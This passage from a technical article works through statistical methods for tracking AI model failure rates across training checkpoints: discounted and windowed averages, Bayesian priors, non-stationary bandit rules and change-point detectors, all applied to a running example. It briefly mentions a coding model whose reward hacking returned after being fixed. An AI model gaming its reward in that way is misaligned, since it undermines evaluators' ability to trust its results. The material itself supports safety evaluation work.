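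The standard method for tracking such a quantity is the *Kalman filter*. At each checkpoint it moves the estimate part of the way towards the newly observed rate. The fraction of the distance it covers, K_g, is its gain. As Donker van Heel and Shephard show, the gain settles at a constant value in a long series, and the filter then becomes a discounted average with λ = 1 − K_g. If q is the variance of one random step divided by the variance of one checkpoint's observed rate, the right discount is

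λ = (2 + q − √((2+q)² − 4)) / 2

This rearranges to q = (1−λ)²/λ. With 100 probes per checkpoint and a failure rate near 5%, the best λ is 0.8 if the rate typically moves by about half a percentage point per checkpoint, 0.63 if it typically moves by one point, and 0.41 if it typically moves by two. When the failure rate is near 20%, the best λ for one-point moves is 0.78, because the observed rates are noisier and each new one should get less weight.

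In this model, no window does quite as well as the best discount. For q = 0.05, the best discount is λ = 0.8, and the best window, which covers eight checkpoints, has a typical error about 8% larger. That difference is small compared with the extra error from choosing the wrong memory length.

The Kalman filter and the discounted average differ slightly early in a series. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) describes the filter as a discounted average whose smoothing factor changes over time. With q = 0.05 and no prior knowledge of the rate, the filter gives the newest result a weight of 51% at the second checkpoint, while the discounted average gives it 56%. By the tenth checkpoint, the weights are 21% and 22%.

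Movellan considers it an advantage that the Kalman filter also estimates its own uncertainty. In the steady state, its error variance equals that of a plain average of b/(1−λ) probes. For λ = 0.8 this is 500 probes, compared with an effective sample size of 900 when the rate is constant. The number is lower because it accounts for how far the rate may have moved since testers collected the old results. A confidence interval that ignores this possible movement will be too narrow.

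The theory assumes normally distributed noise of constant size. Failure counts only roughly fit this assumption, and a rate of 0.1% has much more room to rise than to fall. A random walk also has no tendency to return to a particular level. For quantities that do tend to return to one, Donker van Heel and Shephard offer a version that mixes the discounted average with a fixed anchor. If testers anchored category C at 10% and gave the anchor a tenth of the weight, the category's estimate after the fix would settle at 1.9% instead of 1%.

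### The Bayesian form

Bayesian methods describe knowledge about a failure rate as a probability distribution over its possible values. For results that are either failures or not, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of failures and non-failures. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) gives the updating rule. If testers start with Beta(c, d) and find y failures in b probes, the updated distribution is Beta(c + y, d + b − y).

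In clinical trials, a standard way to discount old data within this scheme is the *power prior*, which raises the likelihood of an earlier trial's results to a power between 0 and 1. For binary outcomes, this amounts to multiplying the old counts by that power, as Bennett, White and colleagues (2021) explain in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*. For example, a power of 0.5 makes 200 earlier patients count as 100.

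Applying a power of λ at each new checkpoint gives a Beta distribution whose parameters are the discounted counts plus the starting counts. With λ = 0.8 and 100 probes per checkpoint, the discounted counts total 500 in a long series, so the distribution has about the spread that the Kalman filter implies. The starting counts matter most for rare failures. If category D has produced no failures, the discounted rate is exactly zero, which is hard to believe. Starting from Beta(1, 1) gives Beta(1, 501), with a mean of 0.2%.

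Choosing the power is the difficult part. Bennett and colleagues note that researchers have to fix it before they see the new data and can tell how well the old data agree with them. As a precaution, researchers commonly repeat the analysis with several values. The simulations in *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials*, for example, discount the historical data by 0%, 50% and 100%. The same discounts per checkpoint would give average estimates of 17%, 10% and 1% for category C at checkpoint 6, while all three would average 5% for category A. A wide spread indicates that past and present disagree and that the testers' conclusion depends on λ.

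It also lets a developer choose the λ that makes a new model look safest. Drug regulators face the same problem. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), asks companies to specify and justify the full prior distribution in the trial protocol, and to give a more detailed justification for priors that borrow outside data. The equivalent for checkpoint testing would be to write down λ or W before running the probes.

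The power can also be calculated from the data. In one of their methods, Bennett and colleagues weight the old data by the probability that the old and new rates are equivalent, within bounds that researchers choose beforehand. Suppose testers treat rates within five percentage points as equivalent. At checkpoint 6, category C has about 100 failures in 500 old probes and one in 100 new ones. The probability of equivalence is close to zero, so the old results immediately lose almost all their weight. Category B has about 20 failures in 500 old probes and 7 in 100 new ones. Its old results keep a weight of roughly 0.7, although the rate has risen at every checkpoint. The method therefore handles large jumps well but responds poorly to slow drift.

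### Discounting by checkpoint or by probe

Garivier and Moulines' version of the discounted average multiplies the weight of every past result by γ each time any arm is played, so probing one category also discounts the results of the other three. This suits their problem, where a change may occur at any play, but not checkpoint testing, where all results from one checkpoint describe the same model.

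If every checkpoint receives 400 probes, discounting per probe gives nearly the same effective sample size as discounting per checkpoint. With γ = 0.999 per probe, the effective sample size per category is 500, compared with 506 for the matching λ of 0.67 applied once per checkpoint.

Discounting per probe does harm when the number of probes varies between checkpoints. Suppose testers run 4,000 probes on a release candidate, 1,000 in each category. With γ = 0.999, the first results end up with 2% of the weight of the last, and the effective sample size per category stays near 500 however many probes they add. For a category with a 5% failure rate, the standard deviation is 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.7 for a plain average of the 1,000 probes. If testers run only 40 probes at a checkpoint, the estimator discounts too little. The older results keep 96% of their weight, even if the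 model has changed as much as usual.

Discounting per probe thus makes forgetting depend on the amount of testing, when it should depend on how much the model has changed. Windows measured in probes have the same weakness. With 400 probes per checkpoint, a window of τ = 1,000 probes keeps half of one checkpoint's results and discards the other half, though both are equally relevant.

Checkpoints are not always evenly spaced. Movellan's version of the discounted average weights each observation by its age, regardless of how many observations came after it. For a model in training, training steps are the natural measure of time. If testers choose λ = 0.8 per 1,000 steps, results from a checkpoint 500 steps back get a weight of √0.8 ≈ 0.89. Steps are only a proxy for how much the failure rate has changed, since a short round of safety training can change it more than a long stretch of other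 training. Testers should also treat a change to the system prompt or filters as a new checkpoint.

### Letting the data choose the window

Testers who don't know how fast a rate drifts can try to infer the right window from the results. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, propose a method for the mirror image of checkpoint testing, in which a model stays fixed while the data it faces change. The mathematics carries over, because both problems come down to estimating the latest average in a series of batches. The method works in four steps:

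1. Compute the average for every possible window, from the latest batch alone to the whole history.
2. Calculate a noise allowance for each window, which shrinks as the window grows.
3. Compare each window's average with that of every shorter window. Any difference beyond their two noise allowances counts as evidence of bias, and the largest such excess is the window's estimated bias.
4. Choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise allowance.

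Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method's error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best achievable balance between bias and noise. After a single jump, the estimate is nearly as good as it would be if the time of the jump were known. When the rate moves by at most Δ per period, with one observation in each, the method achieves the best possible order of error, Δ^(1/3), without needing Δ as an input. The ideal window here is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), which agrees with the cube rule for steady drift.

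The guarantee has little practical use with 100 probes per checkpoint. At checkpoint 6, for example, category C has one failure in the latest 100 probes and 101 in all 600. For a guarantee that holds with 90% probability, the noise allowances of these two windows add up to 27 percentage points. Their averages differ by only 16 points, so the method detects no bias, keeps all six checkpoints and estimates a failure rate of 17%.

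Han and colleagues used much smaller allowances in their experiments, leaving out the term that causes most of this caution. The next table applies their settings to the running example, assuming that every checkpoint produces exactly the expected number of failures.

| Category and checkpoint | True rate | Chosen window | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, checkpoint 20 | 5% | 20 | 5% |
| B, checkpoint 20 | 21% | 17 | 13% |
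| C, checkpoint 6 (after the fix) | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| C, checkpoint 15 (after the return) | 20% | 13 | 7% |

The method handles A and the fix of C perfectly. It does badly on B because the rate changes so slowly that long windows stay within their noise allowances. A fixed window of three would have given 20% there. The method also reacts at once when C's failures disappear but not when they return, although detecting their return matters more for safety testing. This happens because one failure in 100 probes gives a noise allowance of only 2.4 points, while 20 failures give almost 10, so the method treats the latest results as too noisy to use alone.

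In experiments by Han and colleagues, the method usually came close to the best fixed window. They used it to choose between competing prediction models and compared it with windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods. On a slowly drifting quantity, the weekly share of machine-learning preprints about deep learning, the method's average error was 0.0024. The best fixed window, 64 weeks, had an error of 0.0017, and the worst, one week, had an error of 0.0067. On apartment prices in Dubai, which changed more abruptly, the method's error was 0.071, compared with 0.069 for the best window (four months) and 0.095 for the longest. The 64-period window, which was best for the preprints, had an error of 0.091 on the apartment prices.

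Related methods differ mainly in how they detect that a window is too long. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) showed in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* that an algorithm can do almost as well without knowing the size of the drift as with it. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, calculates the noise from the data instead of assuming the worst case. This helps when failure rates are low, because results then vary much less than they do at rates near 50%. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses the longest window that shows no significant shift compared with any shorter one. With small samples, such a rule is likely to miss slow drift such as B's.

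*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses wavelets instead of a window. The simplest wavelets split a series into differences between the averages of neighbouring blocks, which range from single observations to half the series. The method sets small differences to zero as probable noise, shrinks the large ones, rebuilds the series and takes its last value as the estimate. More elaborate wavelets can describe a trend with a few numbers, so they might suit a rate that climbs steadily. But the noise threshold is about five times the standard deviation of a single observation, or about 15 percentage points for 100 probes at a 10% failure rate. With the simplest wavelets, that threshold would remove nearly all of B's rise over 16 checkpoints.

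A cap on the window limits the error from drift that these methods cannot detect. If testers use at most the latest four checkpoints, B's estimate lags by at most 1.5 points, even when the data seem to favour a longer window. However, the cap makes estimates noisier for categories that do not drift. For category A at checkpoint 20, the standard deviation would be 1.1 points, compared with 0.5 using its full history.

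## Choosing the next probe with discounted and sliding-window UCB

The noise and lag formulas assume that every category gets the same number of probes. A tester who wants to find as many failures as possible will favour the categories where the model currently fails most often. Garivier and Moulines analyse two versions of UCB that do this while the failure rates change. One computes the estimate and the padding added to it from discounted results, and the other uses only recent results.

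### The two rules

*Discounted UCB* (D-UCB), which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, works in four steps:

1. Probe every category once.
2. For each category i, compute the discounted failure rate x̄ᵢ and the discounted number of probes Nᵢ. A result's weight is γ raised to the number of probes since, in any category.
3. Give each category the score x̄ᵢ + 2√(ξ ln n / Nᵢ), where n is the sum of all the discounted counts and ξ is a constant, and probe the category with the highest score.
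4. Multiply every category's totals by γ, add the new result to the category just probed, and go back to step 3.

*Sliding-window UCB* (SW-UCB), which Garivier and Moulines introduced, uses only the last τ probes, counted across all categories. If Nᵢ of them went to category i and x̄ᵢ is the share that produced failures, its score after t probes is

x̄ᵢ + √(ξ ln min(t, τ) / Nᵢ)

A category with no results in the window has infinite padding, so it comes next.

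The theorems about both rules require ξ to be slightly above 1/2. Garivier and Moulines' simulations use exactly 1/2, and so do the calculations below.

D-UCB's padding has the extra factor of 2 because half of it covers the bias that a discounted average keeps after a breakpoint, and the other half covers noise. SW-UCB's padding only needs to cover noise.

### How a neglected category gets probed again

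UCB1 also returns to neglected arms, because its padding contains ln t, but it does so less and less often. Between probes 4,000 and 8,000, the padding of a category that is not probed grows by only 4%.

D-UCB multiplies a category's discounted count by γ each time it probes another category. With γ = 0.99605, which the tuning formula below gives for the running example, an unprobed category's padding doubles every 350 probes. In SW-UCB, an unprobed category's padding grows whenever one of its results leaves the window, and after τ probes the window contains none of its results. Both rules therefore keep returning to every category, however rarely it has failed.

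The mechanism also determines how the probes divide. Probing the category with the highest score adds results and narrows its padding, while the other categories' results expire and their padding widens. The scores therefore tend to even out. Suppose the running example's failure rates stayed at their checkpoint 1 values, the window held 379 probes and every estimate were exactly right. The scores would be equal at this division:

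| Category | Failure rate | Results in the window | Padding, points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 266 | 10.6 | 30.6% |
| A | 5% | 45 | 25.6 | 30.6% |
| B | 2% | 36 | 28.6 | 30.6% |
| D | 0.1% | 32 | 30.5 | 30.6% |

C gets 70% of the probes. D, which almost never fails, still gets about one in twelve.

### Why the regret stays limited

The proofs count how often a rule probes category i while another category has a higher failure rate. For SW-UCB, this can happen in three ways.

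The rule may have too little data on category i. Let Δ be the smallest gap between the leading category's rate and i's rate whenever i is not leading. Once the window holds 4ξ ln τ / Δ² results from i, the padding for i is at most Δ/2, which is too small to make up the gap unless an estimate is badly off. The rule can therefore waste about that many probes on i per window length, and the series contains T/τ window lengths.

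A recent breakpoint can also make the estimates badly wrong, because for up to τ probes afterwards the window mixes results from before and after the change. The proof counts all of these probes as wrong choices, which adds τ to the bound for each of the Υ breakpoints.

Finally, chance may push the estimate for i too high by more than its padding, or the leader's estimate too low by more than its own. The proof limits the probability of either to roughly (ln τ)/τ per probe, which adds up to T(ln τ)/τ over the whole series.

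A longer window reduces the first and third costs, which are proportional to (ln τ)/τ, but raises the second. If testers know T and Υ in advance, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines balance these costs with

τ = 2√(T ln T / Υ)

The number of wasted probes is then at most of order √(ΥT ln T), meaning that it grows no faster than a constant multiple of this expression. For D-UCB they choose

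γ = 1 − √(Υ/T)/4

and obtain a bound of order √(ΥT) × ln T, which is larger by a factor of √(ln T). Since a wasted probe costs at most one failure, the regret obeys bounds of the same order.

In the running example, T = 8,000. Counting only category C's two breakpoints, Υ = 2, so

τ = 2√(8,000 × 8.99 / 2) ≈ 379 and γ = 1 − √(2/8,000)/4 ≈ 0.99605

The window is slightly shorter than the 400 probes in one checkpoint. Under D-UCB, a result keeps only about a fifth of its weight one checkpoint later. So both rules discard most of what testers learned from the previous checkpoint, even though A and D never change and B moves by only one point at a time.

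The theorem gives no useful guarantee at this budget. To rule out a category that trails the leader by 15 percentage points, SW-UCB would need 528 results from that category, but the window holds only 379. The required number is smaller than the window only for gaps above 17.7 points. The D-UCB proof assumes that about 1,490 probes are wasted after each breakpoint, or nearly four checkpoints' worth, because the old results take that long to fade.

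The bounds do show how regret grows with the budget. If testers run more probes on the same checkpoints, T rises while Υ stays fixed, and the share of wasted probes tends to zero. If they add checkpoints to the series, they will probably meet more breakpoints. Garivier and Moulines show that when breakpoints occur at a steady rate, their bound grows in proportion to T, so it does not guarantee that a longer series will have a smaller average loss per probe.

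### The simulations

Garivier and Moulines compared both rules with UCB1 and EXP3.S in two invented settings. EXP3.S picks arms at random, favouring those with higher past rewards, and makes no assumptions about how rewards change.

The first setting had three arms and 10,000 plays. Two arms gave a reward 50% and 30% of the time throughout. The third gave a reward 40% of the time, except between plays 3,000 and 5,000, when it did so 90% of the time. D-UCB did almost as well as SW-UCB, and both switched to the new best arm much sooner than EXP3.S and UCB1.

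UCB1 performed best at first. It also reacted quickly to the first breakpoint, because it had played the third arm so rarely that the arm's padding was still wide. After the second breakpoint, it took a very long time to return to the first arm, because the third arm's average by then included most of 2,000 plays at a 90% payout rate. UCB1 could likewise keep probing category C long after that category is fixed.

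The window in this simulation was about 1,200 plays, nearly three times the 429 that the formula gives for two breakpoints. Garivier and Moulines say they tuned the parameters for roughly optimal performance. The formula comes from minimising a loose upper bound, so the window it gives is better treated as a starting point than as the best choice for a given series.

In the second setting, one arm gave a reward 50% of the time, while the other's reward probability cycled smoothly between 10% and 90%. D-UCB and SW-UCB performed almost equally well and tracked the cycles, EXP3.S tracked them less closely, and UCB1 failed to identify the better arm. These results are encouraging for gradual drift, which the theorems do not cover, but swings of 80 percentage points are far larger than most changes between adjacent checkpoints.

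### Gradual drift and variation budgets

The tuning formulas depend on the number of breakpoints but not their size. Category B's failure rate changes at all 19 checkpoint boundaries, so a tester who counted each change as a breakpoint would set Υ = 19 and get a window of only 123 probes. That is much too short for a category whose rate changes by one percentage point at a time.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure change by its total size instead. They take the largest change in any arm's payout rate at each step and assume that these changes add up to at most V, the *variation budget*. The changes may be gradual or abrupt. In the running example, C's rate moves by 19 points at two boundaries, and the largest change at each of the other 17 is B's one-point move, so V = 2 × 0.19 + 17 × 0.01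 = 0.55.

They prove that no rule can guarantee regret of smaller order than (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For a fixed V, doubling the budget multiplies this bound by about 1.59, compared with about 1.41 for regret that grows like √T.

The argument uses a series designed to be as hard as possible for any rule. The series is divided into batches of b plays. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm is better than the rest by about 1/√b, too little to identify it reliably in b plays. The player therefore loses about b × 1/√b = √b per batch. With T/b batches, the total loss is about T/√b, so shorter batches increase the loss. But each change of best arm uses up about 1/√b of the variation budget. If V is fixed, the shortest batch the budget allows is about T^(2/3) plays long, which gives a total loss of about T^(2/3). Many small changes of best arm can therefore be harder to follow than a few large ones.

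Besbes and colleagues come close to this bound with a rule that restarts at fixed intervals, discarding all earlier data. In their simulation with V = 3, averaged over 20,000 runs per data point, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, near the predicted exponent of 2/3. When V also grew with T, the exponent rose towards 1, the point at which average regret per play no longer shrinks as T grows.

Wei and Srivastava adapt the discounted and windowed rules to this setting. Their window is

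τ = K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3)

and their discount factor for D-UCB is 1 − 1/τ. For the running example these give about 946 probes and 0.9989. The window now spans 2.4 checkpoints, much nearer to the three checkpoints that suited category B in the calculations for an equal split.

With this tuning, D-UCB's regret bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of ln T. The bound for Wei and Srivastava's windowed rule, SW-MOSS, doesn't have this factor. Its padding is √(η ln(τ/(K Nᵢ)) / Nᵢ), where η is a constant above 1/2, and it drops to zero once a category has its equal share of the window. If η is close to 1/2 and the estimates are accurate, C would receive about 90% of the probes at the running example's checkpoint 1 rates, compared with 70% under SW-UCB.

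Wei and Srivastava simulated three arms whose rates followed either random walks or smooth waves, with 500 runs each. D-UCB, SW-MOSS and a version of MOSS that restarts periodically all had lower regret than the EXP3-type rules. A discounted version of Thompson sampling, a randomised alternative to UCB, did best while the leading arm stayed the same, but lost more each time the lead changed. Its total regret was higher than that of SW-MOSS.

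Regret grows like √T in the results for breakpoints and like T^(2/3) in those for variation budgets. Suk (2024), in *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, connects these results through the smoothness of the gaps between the arms' rates. If each gap changes by at most δ per play, the lowest regret that any rule can guarantee is of order T × (Kδ)^(1/3) when drift is the main source of regret. The average regret per play therefore grows with the cube root of the drift, as does the estimation error of the adaptive windows described earlier. If the gaps change more smoothly than this, the exponent of T falls from 2/3 towards 1/2. Suk also shows that a rule that schedules fresh exploration at random times can achieve the best rates, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing how fast or how smoothly the gaps change.

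### Sliding-window Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores by drawing random values instead of adding padding to each estimate. *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) analyses a windowed version that gives each category the Beta distribution described earlier, starting from Beta(1, 1) and counting only the last τ probes. The rule draws one random value from each category's distribution and probes the category with the highest value. As a neglected category's results leave the window, its distribution widens, and it produces the highest value more often.

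Suppose the leading category fails 20% of the time and another has produced no failures in 10 probes. The second category's draw exceeds 20% with probability 0.8¹¹, or 9%. After 20 probes without a failure, the probability falls to 1%. A window of 379 contains roughly 15 results from such a category, about half as many as D has under SW-UCB.

Fiandri and colleagues' regret bound applies to any pattern of change. Its first part counts the rounds in which data from the window can be misleading, meaning those where the current best arm's lowest rate during the last τ plays is no higher than some other arm's highest. The second part, of order T ln τ / (Δ²τ), covers mistakes in the remaining rounds, where Δ is the smallest gap in those rounds.

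This count suits checkpoint testing better than a count of breakpoints, because changes matter only if they affect the order of the categories. B's steady rise from checkpoint 7 to 14 doesn't increase the count, since B already leads. The analysis also corrects errors in an earlier proof for the same rule.

### Why quiet categories still need probes

A rule that loses very little when nothing changes must do badly after some changes. Garivier and Moulines prove this by starting with a problem in which the rates stay constant. They divide the plays into equal stretches, pick one at random and raise the worst arm above all the others for just that stretch. A rule that rarely plays the arm makes few plays of it in most stretches, so it will usually miss the change. Its expected regret on the altered problem is at least

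constant × T / (its regret on the unaltered problem)

UCB1's regret on an unchanging problem grows like ln T, where T is the number of plays. On some problems with two breakpoints, its regret must therefore be at least of order T / ln T, which is almost proportional to T. No rule can keep its regret below the order of √T on both kinds of problem.

Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, quote a version with an explicit constant. For two arms and a long enough series, a rule with regret R on an unchanging problem has regret of at least T/(22R) on some problem with two breakpoints. With T = 8,000 and R = 50, this lower bound would be only about 7 failures. The result helps explain how regret grows over long series, but it is of little use for a budget of this size.

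Suppose a category receives one probe in every hundred, or four per checkpoint, and its failure rate jumps from 1% to 20%. There is a 41% chance that none of the next checkpoint's four probes produces a failure.

*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a rule should play every arm once every √(KT/Υ) rounds, up to a constant factor, even if the arm is clearly doing badly. In the running example, that means once every 126 probes, or about three times per checkpoint. If a category's failure rate jumped to 20%, three probes would find no failures about half the time. The formula minimises regret over a long series and does not ensure that testers notice a change at the first checkpoint where it occurs.

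The proof relies on changes that can start at any time and end before the rule detects them. Checkpoint testers know when rates can change, so they can reserve some probes for each category at every checkpoint. Fourteen probes in a category give a 96% chance of at least one failure if its rate has jumped to 20%, but only a 25% chance if it has risen to 2%.

### If failure rates could only fall

Quiet categories would need much less attention if failure rates could never rise. Bandit researchers call arms whose rewards only decline *rotting*. Seznec and colleagues developed a rule for these arms called RAW-UCB, which calculates an upper confidence bound for each arm from its latest result, its latest two, its latest three and so on up to its whole history, then scores the arm by the lowest bound.

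This works because, if an arm never improves, an average of its old results can only overstate its current rate. Unless the sample is unlucky, each window therefore gives a valid upper limit for the next play, and the lowest limit is the most informative. If an arm can improve, old results may understate its current rate, and the lowest limit may be far too low.

For rotting arms, RAW-UCB's regret grows only logarithmically between breakpoints, and the rule does not require T, Υ or V as inputs. The worst-case regret rates are still √(ΥKT) for breakpoints and (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) for variation budgets. Falling failure rates can still create many small gaps that are hard to detect, but they rule out the unnoticed rise that the other lower bound depends on.

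Seznec and colleagues also tested the rule on click rates for news articles on Yahoo's front page, which tended to fall during the evening and night. They kept the occasional rises in the data. With tuned padding, RAW-UCB consistently beat EXP3.S, especially on a day when one article led by a wide margin.

For a model under development, the assumption would mean that fixes always last and training never creates new weaknesses. B and C both violate it, and so did the coding model whose reward hacking returned. After C's failures return at checkpoint 15, some of RAW-UCB's averages would still include the long quiet period. The lowest bound would come from one of these averages and keep C's score low despite the new failures.

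### What the rules would do in the running example

With an equal split of the 379-probe window, each category has about 95 results, and SW-UCB's padding is 17.7 percentage points. D-UCB's padding is 41.8 points because of the factor of 2 and because its discounted counts total only 253 probes. When C is quiet, the differences between the failure rates are smaller than either padding. At checkpoint 6, SW-UCB would settle at 37% of probes for B, 28% for A, 18% for C and 17% for D. D-UCB would stay even closer to an equal split, with B at 30% and D at 21%.

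The rules divide the probes very unequally when one category stands out. At checkpoint 1, SW-UCB gives category C about 70% of the probes, while D-UCB gives it 45%. These rules can therefore still adapt on a small budget, but only to large differences.

SW-UCB would react quickly when C's failure rate returns to 20%. At checkpoint 14, C gets about 12% of the probes and has 46 results in the window. Each failure raises C's estimate by about two points, while each extra result narrows its padding by only 0.3 points. At a 20% failure rate, a probe of C therefore raises its score on average, and SW-UCB then probes C more often.

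The rule responds more slowly to the fix at checkpoint 6, because C's old failures stay in the window for up to 379 probes. Even if this delay sent all 400 probes at that checkpoint to C, testers would find only about 13 fewer failures than with the settled division.

Like UCB1's, the padding of both rules is wider than necessary for low failure rates. *kl-UCB*, which Besson and colleagues prefer because it is known to outperform UCB, takes the observed rate into account. Applied to a sliding window, its score is the highest rate q for which

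N × [p̂ ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln τ

Here p̂ is the observed failure rate and N is the number of results. The expression in brackets, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly a true rate of q would fit the observed one. With 95 results, the padding shrinks from 17.7 points to 16.2 if the observed rate is 20%, to 11.5 if it is 5%, and to 6.1 if it is zero.

The next table estimates what each rule would find over the whole series. It assumes that every estimate equals the current true rate and that the split of probes adjusts immediately to keep all scores equal. Noise and delays after each change would alter the totals somewhat.

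| Rule | Failures found | Probes of D | Chance of finding no failure in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 561 | 2,000 | 13.5% |
| D-UCB | about 740 | about 1,400 | 25% |
| SW-UCB | about 940 | about 850 | 43% |
| SW-UCB with kl-UCB scores | about 1,050 | about 470 | 62% |
| Perfect knowledge | 1,280 | 0 | 100% |

By this estimate, SW-UCB finds about two thirds more failures than an even split. It finds only slightly more than the 920 that testers would find by probing B alone, but they could not know in advance that B was a good choice. Tighter padding adds about 110 more.

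Each change that finds more failures also takes probes away from D, the most serious category. With kl-UCB scores, testers would more likely than not finish all 20 checkpoints without seeing a failure in D.

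## Detecting a change and discarding the old data

Discounts and windows discard old results at a steady pace, even for a category such as A, whose failure rate never changes. The alternative is to keep every result until a statistical test indicates that the rate has changed, and then *restart* by discarding the stored results and estimating the rate from new ones.

Such a test can give a *false alarm* when nothing has changed, which throws away good data. It can also detect a real change late. The *detection delay* is the number of probes between a change and the alarm. A lower alarm threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

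Liu, Lee and Shroff (2018), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, put a price on both. For UCB combined with any change detector, their bound on the number of plays wasted on an inferior arm is, apart from a small constant,

(breakpoints + false alarms) × relearning cost + breakpoints × average delay + forced plays

Relearning an arm takes about 4 ln T / Δ² plays, where Δ is the arm's smallest gap to the leader. In the running example, that is about 1,600 probes for a category 15 percentage points behind. A false alarm adds as much relearning to the bound as a real change does. The bound's last term counts the plays that the rule makes only to supply the detector with data.

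### Three detectors

Liu and colleagues' own rule, *CUSUM-UCB*, detects changes with two cumulative sums. It averages an arm's first M results to get a baseline. For each later result, it subtracts the baseline and an allowance ε and adds the difference to the first sum, resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. The second sum tracks drops below the baseline in the same way. If either sum reaches a threshold h, the rule discards that arm's results and keeps those of the other arms.

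Suppose C's baseline is 1%, with ε = 0.05 and h = 5. While C's failure rate stays at 1%, the upper sum shrinks by 0.05 per probe on average, so it remains near zero. At a 20% failure rate, it grows by an average of 0.14 per probe and reaches 5 after about 36 probes. The sum can also detect gradual drift. If category B has a baseline of 2% and gets 100 probes per checkpoint, its sum starts to grow once B's failure rate passes 7%, and without noise it would reach 5 during checkpoint 9.

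Testers have to choose M, ε and h in advance, and the regret guarantee assumes that every change is at least 3ε, or 15 points here. B's one-point steps are far smaller. The guarantee is also in doubt because Besson and colleagues found mistakes in its proof. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a random number of observations, but the inequality requires a fixed number.

*Monitored UCB* (M-UCB), which Cao and colleagues published in 2019, has a simpler test. As Besson and colleagues describe it, the detector takes the latest w results from an arm and compares the average of the first half with that of the second. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the rule restarts every arm. Testers must choose w and the threshold, and they need to know the number of breakpoints to get the best regret bound.

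A single threshold suits some categories better than others. With w = 200 and a threshold of 10 points, the difference for category A has a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so false alarms are rare. For C at a 20% failure rate, the standard deviation is 5.7 points, so each comparison of two separate blocks of 100 probes has about an 8% chance of a false alarm. B's rate differs by only one point between neighbouring blocks, so the detector would probably never flag its rise.

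*GLR-klUCB*, Besson and colleagues' rule, combines kl-UCB scores with a generalised likelihood-ratio test. The test asks how much better two failure rates explain an arm's results than one does. Suppose there are n results since the last restart. For a possible change after the first s of them, the statistic is

s × kl(p̂₁, p̂) + (n − s) × kl(p̂₂, p̂)

where p̂₁ is the failure rate before the split, p̂₂ the rate after it, p̂ the overall rate, and kl the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in kl-UCB. The detector calculates this for every possible split and gives an alarm if the largest value reaches a threshold. Testers don't need to know how many changes to expect, how large they will be or what the rates are. They choose a false-alarm probability δ and the amount of forced exploration.

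### The likelihood-ratio test on category C

Suppose testers have kept all of C's results since the fix at checkpoint 6. By the end of checkpoint 14 they have 900 probes with the expected nine failures. At checkpoint 15, C's failure rate returns to 20%, and the next 100 probes produce 20 failures. The overall rate is then 29 in 1,000, or 2.9%. The old results contribute 900 × 0.0085 = 7.7 to the statistic and the new ones contribute 100 × 0.231 = 23.1, for a total of 30.8.

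Besson and colleagues give two thresholds. They prove that the larger one keeps the probability of ever giving a false alarm below δ if the rate never changes. Their simulations suggest that it is somewhat conservative, so for practical use they recommend the smaller one, ln(n^(3/2)/δ), although there is no such proof for this test with that threshold. The following table uses δ = 5% and assumes that C produces exactly the expected number of failures.

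| Probes of C since its return | Statistic | Simple threshold | Proved threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (checkpoint 15) | 30.8 | 13.4 | 48.5 |
| 200 (checkpoints 15–16) | 49.9 | 13.5 | 48.8 |
| 300 (checkpoints 15–17) | 63.5 | 13.6 | 49.0 |
| Only 10 at checkpoint 15 | 4.1 | 13.2 | 48.3 |

With 100 probes, the simple threshold will almost certainly give an alarm at the first checkpoint, because 12 failures are enough and the chance of at least 12 is about 99% at a 20% failure rate. The proved threshold requires a second checkpoint, and even then an alarm is only slightly more likely than not, because the statistic is very close to the threshold.

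An older version of the test replaces kl(x, y) with 2(x − y)². Its proved threshold is only about 14.5, but its statistic is also much smaller, at 6.5, 11.8 and 16.2 after one, two and three checkpoints, so the alarm would come after the third. Unlike the likelihood ratio, the squared difference does not reflect how unusual 20 failures are for a category that normally produces one.

The fix at checkpoint 6 is harder to confirm. With 100 failures in the 500 earlier probes, the simple threshold raises an alarm immediately, but the proved threshold doesn't until checkpoint 9. B drifts gradually, with no jump, and the simple threshold raises an alarm only at checkpoint 16, when B's failure rate is 17% and its full-history average is 9.5%. The proved threshold raises no alarm in all 20 checkpoints. A fixed window of three checkpoints would have lagged B's failure rate by one percentage point throughout,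 so testers who expect gradual drift should not rely on a detector alone.

### Why detectors need forced exploration

C's failure rate has risen twentyfold at checkpoint 15, but with ten probes the statistic is 4.1, far below both thresholds. The expected statistic would reach the simple threshold with about 36 probes and the proved one with about 195. The detector can therefore miss a real change because of how testers divide the budget, even if its statistics are sound.

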